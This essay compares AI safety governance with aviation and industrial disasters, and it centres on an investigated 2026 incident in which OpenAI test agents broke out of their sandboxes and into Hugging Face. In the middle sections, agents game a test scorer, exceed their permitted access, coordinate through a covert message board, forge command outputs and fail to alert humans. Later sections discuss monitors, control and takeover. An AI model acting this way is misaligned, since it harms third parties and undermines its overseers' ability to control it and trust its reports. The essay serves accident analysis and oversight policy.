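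Frontier AI developers have even more control over their own approvals than Boeing had. Boeing's representatives acted for an agency that could withhold a certificate. An AI developer's staff choose which dangers to test for, design many of the tests and judge whether the results are good enough. The company then decides whether to release the model. No American law requires a general safety certificate before release, although the government has blocked some releases without publishing its criteria.

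Outsiders examine some models, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. When a company allows more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that the public is right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework".

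### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

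These laws resemble aviation's rules for reporting accidents more than its confidential reporting of near misses. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If aviation had used the same approach, Lion Air would not have had to report the flight on which a third pilot saved the crew, because nobody was hurt. California also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only an anonymous yearly summary, which is unlikely to give engineers at another company enough detail to find the same fault in their own model.

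Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

In the voluntary accord they reached with the White House on 29 September 2026, the companies promised to undergo external audits sooner, address cybersecurity and biological risks, and cooperate on safety standards. Steinbock, a hostile critic of the administration, reports that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". But the accord gives nobody the power to stop a company if an auditor finds a dangerous capability. Legal authority alone would not be enough either, because the FAA could have grounded the MAX after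 the first crash but chose not to.

### A proposal for auditing AI

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that examine the whole company as well as its models. Auditors would check a developer's claims against its internal records, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would look for four kinds of risk:

- people misusing the model on purpose, for example in cyberattacks
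- the model behaving in ways its developer did not intend
- theft of the model or of users' data
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them and draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and examine the company's risks as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

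Reviewers who relied on Boeing's hazard table would have assessed the wrong version of MCAS, which was limited to 0.6 degrees. An audit of an AI system can go out of date in the same way. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. They also recommend automatic monitoring of the parts that change quickly.

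Auditors paid by the company they examine can face the same conflict of interest as Boeing's representatives. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moved between a developer and an auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain work from such a system, but they acknowledge the risk that audits could turn into box-ticking.

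Aviation offers some evidence that audits help. IATA runs a safety audit for airlines. In 2025, airlines on the audit's register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But careful airlines may be more likely to join, and many of the others fly from worse airports under weaker regulators, so it is unclear how much of the difference the audits caused.

### What AI has and what it lacks

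| Source of aviation's safety | Aviation | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | A regulator certifies each design | No general certificate |
| Independent investigation | Governments have a duty to investigate | No permanent body has this duty |
| Near-miss reports | Confidential, and shared between airlines | State laws mostly cover serious harm |
| Compulsory repairs | Regulators can order them across a fleet | Mostly left to the developer |
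| Experience | About 39 million flights a year | Far more uses, but of models that soon change |

AI failures are in some ways easier to investigate and fix than aircraft failures. A developer can keep records of everything an agent did, and can often rerun the same model under the same conditions. It can also change every copy on its own servers within hours, whereas the MAX was grounded for 20 months. Outsiders benefit only if the developer shares its records and makes the change.

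Most of what AI lacks is institutional, and governments could create it without a scientific breakthrough. Developers could start exchanging reports of near misses now. An investigation board would need more, including staff who could interpret a developer's records and the legal right to obtain them.

The speed of change in AI is harder to fix. Aviation's accident rate fell as investigators studied designs that stayed in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash protected thousands of later flights. Some lessons will carry over between AI models, especially those about permissions and monitoring, but a developer can't assume that a fault it trained out of one model will be absent from the next. The final report on the Lion Air crash took a year, and an AI investigation that took as long might describe a model its developer had already withdrawn.

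## The OpenAI agent break-in of July 2026: an AI accident investigated from outside

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant them to have no internet access. No permanent body has a duty to investigate AI accidents. The outside investigators were three researchers whom OpenAI had agreed to let in.

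Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far smaller than in the AI "Chernobyl" that Hinton predicts. But the accident left unusually detailed records, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and sent each other tens of thousands of messages.

### The isolation OpenAI intended

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products.

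According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents. The agents could install software from an internal package store, which had limited internet access so that it could fetch the packages.

Almost all the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. About 5 per cent ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public.

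### The break-in

On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the package store and began using the store to leave each other messages. Two days later, one of them found Hugging Face account passwords that were already exposed online. On 11 July, the agents used these passwords and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to start running their own commands on its servers. OpenAI's technical report counts 41 affected servers and four stolen private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

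Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, and it told the public a day later.

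A separate attack on OpenAI's own network led the company to the connection. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind, and agents gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 p.m. UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for OpenAI's security software. This account comes from OpenAI alone, because the outside investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

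### What the investigators found

Two of the three researchers came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

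The agents' apparent motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to examine their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main motive. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records.

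In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since many agents already had a flag and kept going. The agents were also wrong about the scorer, which in OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have submitted the flags and passed.

Hard tasks made this behaviour much more likely. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, although the designers of ExploitGym had not intended that.

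The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulation. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some said they had no way to do so, though they had not looked for one.

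### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates, and it and METR agreed on seven questions to investigate about the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

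The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. In one case it described an agent's plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms, and METR could not rule out that it had lied elsewhere. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded results of their commands. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

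METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The free access and this worry are weaknesses, but METR did more than the independent adviser on the Nimrod, who approved the safety work without reading the reports. When METR pointed out that its first set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI supplied about four times as many.

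### The warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem at least three times before the break-in.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's reports do not say |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test using the package store as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
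| 5 July | The store had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |

These were precursors in the strict sense, and the closest parallel is the Davis-Besse warning that never reached Three Mile Island. OpenAI's warnings only had to pass between people at the same company. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days before the 5 July outage, but OpenAI says that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the outage.

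The repair on 5 and 6 July also resembles AECL's change to the Therac-25's switches after the Hamilton accident. OpenAI's security team closed the route it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of the restart.

An earlier sign had appeared in training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The training procedure reinforced this rule-breaking automatically, without anyone having to approve it, whereas people at NASA had to argue for each new decision to accept damaged O-rings, and their arguments left a paper trail.

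The staff on call on 27 June were apparently in the best position to stop the work. OpenAI has not explained why they advised against it, whether they could have stopped the test themselves, or whom the team that noticed the problem in May had told. METR's agreement did not allow it to investigate these questions, which an inquiry like the Rogers Commission would probably have asked first.

### Safeguards with a shared weakness

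OpenAI's two main barriers separated the agents from the internet and from each other. Both depended on the package store, the equivalent of the fuel depot's float. Until the July repair, many of the sandboxes also shared one set of login details for the store.

A third safeguard, automated monitoring, was missing. OpenAI already used monitors to read models' reasoning during much of its training and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents stated their plans openly. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the ones it had in July might not have done as well. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and the people who received the one on 27 June let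 the test continue.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run on hold. It cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

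It also removed the package store from the research sandboxes, added separate layers of network isolation and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers.

Under a new OpenAI rule, when a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Such a rule would have been useful on the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's engineers instead had to prove that the rocket was dangerous.

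Despite the August changes, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This faster stop would have saved little time on 19 July if most of the five and a half hours went on working out what was happening. During the second pause OpenAI also committed to safety cases. In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

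### The authorities step in

In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer. CBS News reported that the agency was looking into safety incidents. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its work is a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the practices.

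An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This objection has some merit. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, although those models had internet access by mistake and did not have to escape.

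The complaint alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. No court has ruled on the claim, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. California's incident-reporting law would not necessarily have revealed the others, since it mostly covers serious harm.

### Faster than most inquiries, but less independent

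OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August, less than seven weeks after the break-in. The final report on the Lion Air crash took a year, and the IAEA took six years to correct its account of Chernobyl. The break-in was easier to investigate in one respect, because the evidence was already text on a computer. But fast reports can be wrong. The first official explanation of Chernobyl, for example, took only four months and blamed the wrong people.

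Hugging Face's own records made it harder for OpenAI to control the story. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, with contributions from OpenAI. The Soviet ministry had far more control over the story of the 1975 Leningrad accident. The 19 July attack stayed inside OpenAI, so no victim could publish a second account of it.

METR's outside investigation was weaker than those into the older disasters. METR could request data but not demand it, whereas American crash investigators don't need an airline's permission, and the Rogers Commission questioned managers about their decisions and published their answers. In July, METR had called for companies to log such incidents routinely and, ideally, have independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder. The alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 emerged from an investigation by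 a state that could issue subpoenas, which suggests that voluntary access is not enough.

### A system that kept looking for a way out

The break-in can be read as a containment failure like those described in the older inquiries. Two barriers shared a weak point, staff saw warnings and carried on, and a repair fixed one fault but not its cause. The remedies are mostly ordinary, such as stronger isolation between computers and fewer shared passwords. OpenAI also found that when it ran the research test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. On this reading, a careful engineer could have prevented the accident with existing methods.

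On the other reading, the industrial analogy does not hold here, because the system that failed was pursuing an objective. Closing the backup valve at Three Mile Island stopped the stuck valve from draining the reactor, but the agents looked for another way out after OpenAI's repair. They also divided the work, set up coordinators and recruited agents near the end of their runs to sacrifice their chance of passing so that the others could learn about the scorer.

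Agents are harder to contain when they can cooperate. Suppose 20,000 agents take a test, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. A safeguard that reliable would be excellent in a fuel depot, but here it would probably fail on the first day, because the chance that at least one agent succeeds is about 86 per cent. On average only two agents would find a way out on their own, but if they all share a message board, the first to succeed can tell the rest.

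Each reading explains a different part of the accident. Poor containment explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them for days. The agents' pursuit of an objective explains why fixing the known flaws did not make the system safe, and why a low past failure rate would be a poor guide to the next test. The accident also weakens LeCun's comparison with test flights, because it harmed a company that did not know the test was taking place, whereas a test flight mainly endangers the crew who agreed to fly.

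The agents were still far from the misaligned superintelligence that Russell worries about. They were working to pass a test, wrote their plans in plain language, and mostly tried to deceive an automatic scorer rather than people. Staff were able to shut the tests down once they finally decided to.

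## What the cases share, and how far they apply to advanced AI

The "trust the engineers" argument claims that engineers know what is dangerous, that their organisations act on that knowledge, and that someone outside can check. The last column of the table shows which of these claims failed in each case, using the labels "knowing", "acting" and "checking".

| Case | What people believed | What was true | Who knew beforehand | What failed |
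|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The emergency stop would shut the reactor down | With few rods in the core, it first strengthened the reaction | The designers, from 1983, but not the operators | Knowing (in part), acting, checking |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A rising level in the pressurizer meant the core had enough water | The core was losing water through a stuck valve | Engineers at the reactor's maker, from 1977 | Acting, checking |
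| Challenger, 1986, and Columbia, 2003 | Damage that shuttles had survived was tolerable | Worse damage of the same kind could destroy a shuttle | Thiokol's engineers; some at NASA suspected it | Acting |
| Therac-25, 1985–1987 | An overdose was impossible | Two software faults could each cause one | Nobody, though a hospital physicist asked about the danger in 1985 | Knowing, checking |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | The yield would be about 6 megatons, and no fallout would reach inhabited islands | The yield was 15 megatons, and fallout covered Rongelap | Nobody | Knowing |
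| Fukushima, 2011 | Serious core damage had a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year | One tsunami could cut off nearly all power | TEPCO and its regulator, from 2006 | Acting, checking |
| Piper Alpha, 1988, and Nimrod, 2006 | The pump was ready to run; the aircraft was "safe anyway" | The pump had no safety valve; fuel could reach a hot duct | The day shift; mechanics and BAE's engineers, in part | Acting, checking |
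| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Pilots would correct an MCAS fault within seconds | MCAS could act repeatedly on one false reading, and a test pilot took more than ten seconds | Several Boeing employees, each in part | Acting, checking |
| OpenAI break-in, 2026 | The agents could not reach the internet or each other | The package store let them do both | Staff who saw earlier incidents in May and June | Acting, checking |

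In seven of the nine rows, an organisation failed to act on something that some of its own or its supplier's people already knew. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, AECL did not know about the faults in the Therac-25's software, but it delayed adding the independent sensor that outsiders had asked for.

### Known hazards or unforeseen combinations

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs argue that people knew about the hazards behind such disasters and failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the common idea that these disasters are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff ran a test showing that its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's model.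 About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

Perrow thought that in complex, tightly linked systems, small failures can combine in ways nobody can foresee. Kroll and colleagues cite him with approval and agree that a system can fail while every part works. They differ from him more over remedies. Perrow distrusted extra safeguards because each one adds new interactions. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson, who thinks a safeguard can help if engineers derive it from a model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model.

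Challenger, Fukushima, the 737 MAX and the OpenAI break-in all support Kroll and colleagues' argument. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The newspaper relied on the emails and on unnamed staff. If its account is right, the employees had identified a safeguard that was missing in July.

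Perrow's view fits the control room at Three Mile Island better, and it fits part of Chernobyl. The RBMK's designers knew about the fault in the rods and had measured the effect of losing water, but they had not worked out what the two would do together at low power. The Therac-25's editing fault also needed an unlikely combination of a typing mistake and an operator quick enough to correct it within eight seconds. Castle Bravo fits neither view well, because the physicists predicted the wrong yield without ignoring a warning and without a chain of small failures.

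Kroll and colleagues are too generous to Chernobyl's operators when they write that investigators found no departure from procedure. The IAEA's 1992 revision withdrew most of the charges against the operators but kept the charge that they ran the reactor with too few control rods. Kroll and colleagues' mistake only slightly weakens their argument, because the designers' silence about the rods supports it better than the operators' conduct does.

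The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the break-in. Perrow believed that even flawless management could not prevent such accidents. The break-in is not a test of that belief, because OpenAI's management was far from flawless.

Hindsight also makes hazards look better known than they were. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers raise 1,000 concerns during a project, and one turns out to describe the cause of a crash. Investigators will search the files until they find the memo that raised it, and it will look damning. A manager choosing one concern at random before the crash would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it.

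Kroll and colleagues' view holds despite this objection because many of the remedies were cheap. Bert Dunn wanted new instructions for operators. Hospital advisers wanted one more sensor on the Therac-25, and Boeing could have connected MCAS to a second sensor that was already on the aircraft. OpenAI already ran monitors on much of its other work. Managers could have justified fixes like these without knowing which warning would come true. Challenger was a harder case because redesigning the joint would have been expensive and might have grounded the shuttle.

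### What a list of disasters can't show

All nine cases are in the table because something went badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often engineers fail. Suppose managers ignore a warning in 900 of 1,000 hazardous projects, and 10 of those 900 end in disaster, while none of the other 100 do. Anyone who studies only the disasters will find an ignored warning every time, yet a project with an ignored warning has only about a 1.1 per cent chance of disaster. NASA and Thiokol made a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damaged O-rings.

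One counterexample is still enough to refute the claim that engineers always build in safety, and the table includes several from wealthy organisations with skilled staff and strong reasons to be careful. The cases also show how failures happen, which helps engineers look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. They don't refute Pinker's more careful claim that technology has become much safer on average, because the fall in accident deaths is measured across everyone and already takes the nine disasters into account.

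People who cite airliners and bridges are choosing their cases too. Those technologies became safe partly because people survived the early failures and had decades to learn from them. No list of past cases could include a technology that killed everyone. To get a fair failure rate, someone would have to list hazardous technologies before knowing how they turned out, then follow all of them. Even then, the rate would depend on whether nuclear power counted as one technology or as a dozen designs.

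### Forecasts that failed

Predictions of disaster have often been wrong too. In his Guardian review of *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that history is full of catastrophic risks that people played down, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. He replies that it is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, from Malthus's population crisis to Y2K. Yudkowsky himself once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that someone who is overconfident, inconsistent and has repeatedly predicted doom can still be right.

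The failure of past extinction forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to review them if one had come true. But the nanotechnology Yudkowsky expected did not arrive either, and survivors can observe that. His forecast therefore counts against his judgement of how fast technology develops, though it is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous once it existed.

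Both sides cite Y2K as evidence. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date came. Sceptics call it a false alarm, while people who did the repairs often say the warnings led to work that prevented failures.

The quiet night can't settle the argument, because it was likely whether the repairs had averted a real danger or the danger had been exaggerated. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50 per cent chance the danger was real. With the repairs, the chance of a quiet night was 90 per cent if the danger was real and 95 per cent if it was exaggerated. After the quiet night, that person's estimate should fall only to 49 per cent. If nobody had made any repairs, and a real danger had therefore left only a 10 per cent chance of a quiet night,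 the estimate should have fallen to about 10 per cent.

Comparing places that did many repairs with places that did few would be more informative but not conclusive, because the places that did few may have had fewer old computers or used programs that a supplier elsewhere had already fixed.

### Barnett's objection to analogies

In *Against most AI risk analogies*, the researcher Matthew Barnett objects to most of the comparisons people use to argue about AI. He argues that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments, and that a vivid comparison can suggest a detailed model of AI where none exists. He also accuses people worried about AI of a double standard, because they readily attack the comparison between AI and Google Maps while using analogies of their own. Ajeya Cotra, for example, points out that programmers wrote Google Maps line by line, whereas nobody writes a trained model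 that way. Barnett accepts this, but asks whether comparing people facing superintelligence with chimpanzees facing people is much better.

Some readers replied that nobody can think or communicate without analogies, so giving them up is impossible. One suggested treating analogies as weak evidence that should give way to explicit models and statistics on similar cases. Another thought writers should pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain their choice. Both habits are sensible, but neither provides a way to choose between two plausible analogies.

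Barnett's objection weakens some uses of the nine cases more than others. The comparison between a chain reaction and self-improving AI is an analogy in his sense. Its strength depends on AI having something like a reactor's threshold, and nobody has measured one. But when managers at Boeing and OpenAI both work under a deadline, their situations are literally similar. An AI company is an organisation with staff, budgets and competitors, so evidence about how organisations handle warnings applies to it directly unless someone can explain why it should be an exception.

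Technical comparisons can pass Barnett's test if they name a mechanism that people can look for. The fuel depot's two safeguards failed together because they shared a float, so an engineer can check whether two AI safeguards also share a component. At OpenAI, the shared component was the package store.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that ordinary methods can keep AI safe. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

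Kapoor and Narayanan take much of their evidence from software. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, describes the first computer worms, programs that spread through networks and did billions of dollars of damage. Engineers responded by improving operating systems and browsers, releasing repairs faster and paying people to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Programs that find security flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that 15-year-olds brought down major websites.

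They prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to strict control over who can have advanced AI. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best.

The OpenAI break-in changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think the break-in was mainly a security failure that known methods would have prevented. But they no longer suggest that old methods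 will always be enough, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose relying more on control than on alignment, and think extra spending on control would achieve more. Alignment means giving a model the aims its developers intend, while control means preventing harm even if its aims are wrong. They want better research, tools that companies can easily install, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written a year earlier by their critics at the AI Futures Project, disputes that control without alignment would be enough. It also objects to setting some dangers aside as merely speculative.

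Kapoor and Narayanan's admission about precautions concerns the claim that organisations will act, which failed in seven of the table's nine rows. Their optimism therefore depends on changing organisations as well as on engineering. Aviation shows that organisations can change, but this took regulators, investigators and many crashes.

They also argue that if agents improve gradually, people should see many clumsy rogue agents before a competent one. The break-in became public while such agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. If monitors have an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each escape attempt, the chance that they miss every attempt is 59 per cent for five attempts and about 1 in 38,000 for 100. The argument is therefore good if attempts are frequent and the chances of catching them are independent, but copies of one model might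 all use the same trick that the monitors miss.

### System safety without "risk from AI"

Kroll and colleagues agree that AI is not exceptional, but they see the danger in the companies, workers, rules and machines that surround a model. They say many people wrongly assume that AI is so new or alien that safety work must start from nothing. They reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat it as a disaster in itself, and questions about hypothetical future inventions, especially when these distract from systems already in use. One such system chose patients for extra medical care using past spending as a measure of illness. American hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the system underestimated how ill Black patients were.

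Kroll and colleagues also make a version of Russell's remark about bridges, pointing out that nobody speaks of "responsible civil engineering" or "trustworthy medicine", because those fields have institutions that make safety a normal duty. They want AI companies to acquire such institutions, which is compatible with Russell's demand that AI be built from parts that people understand.

Their main evidence that software companies can do this is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large websites running. A team agrees in advance how much failure it will accept. For example, a service that promises to work 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the team exceeds the limit, it delays new features. Managers can usually override the limit, but they must explain why afterwards. Kroll and colleagues credit the discipline's advocates, who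 pressed managers to commit in advance to a reputation for reliability despite short-term pressure to release products, more than the idea that reliability suits everyone. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and two other writers on technology policy (2026) make a related argument about the break-in. They say that investigators who study only the models' behaviour risk giving the company a defence. METR's agreement with OpenAI had this limit, since it covered what the agents did and excluded how the company responded. But misalignment and bad management can both explain the break-in. The agents pursued the wrong aim, and managers ran them without monitors.

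Refusing to discuss future systems fits badly with Kroll and colleagues' advice. They recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why. They also praise designs that remove a hazard before anyone builds the system. A developer trying to build superintelligence could clearly use both. Kroll and colleagues could answer that such an analysis needs a specific system and setting, and that most discussions of superintelligence describe neither. Yet Barrett and colleagues applied Leveson's method to loss of control with fairly modest assumptions. *Engineering a Safer World* also applies the method, and treats loss of control as a gradual process rather than one decisive moment, which gives an analyst more places to look for safeguards.

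### The argument that there is no second try

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is worse than any of the nine cases. *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic summary of their book, presents their thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably" to that claim.

The claim that nobody gets a second try depends on several steps:

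1. Developers can safely test only systems that are too weak, or too well contained, to take over.
2. A system with the wrong aims, if it is capable enough to understand its situation, has a reason to behave well until it can win.
3. Good behaviour in the tests is therefore poor evidence of how the system will behave once it could take over.
4. If it does take over, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

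If each of ten attempts at a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of failing, engineers can expect one failure, and they will usually learn from it. But if one failure ends everything, the same failure rate leaves only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten attempts. Engineers made airliners safe through trial and error, which they could not rely on in the second case.

The calculation about igniting the atmosphere is the earlier example closest to advanced AI, because the physicists could not find out by trying it, but they had a theory to work from. The nine disasters can't confirm the fourth step, because people survived each one and could investigate it.

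In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier complains of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the book doesn't fully explain. The first step needs the most explanation. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, developers may be able to test systems that are almost capable of taking over, and learn from failures they survive. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the question of where AI is heading from the question of how fast and how far it will go, which people often answer together. Someone can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI is heading towards superintelligence and still expect enough time for second tries.

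Another review, India's World's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, focuses less on whether their certainty is justified than on the experiment having "no undo button". According to the reviewer, they want people to treat superintelligence as a sensible engineer would treat a reactor behaving strangely, by shutting it down at once. Chernobyl makes this an awkward comparison, since pressing the shutdown button there set off the explosion. Stopping early is still the right instinct, but someone has to check beforehand that the shutdown will work.

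### How AI differs from a reactor or an airliner

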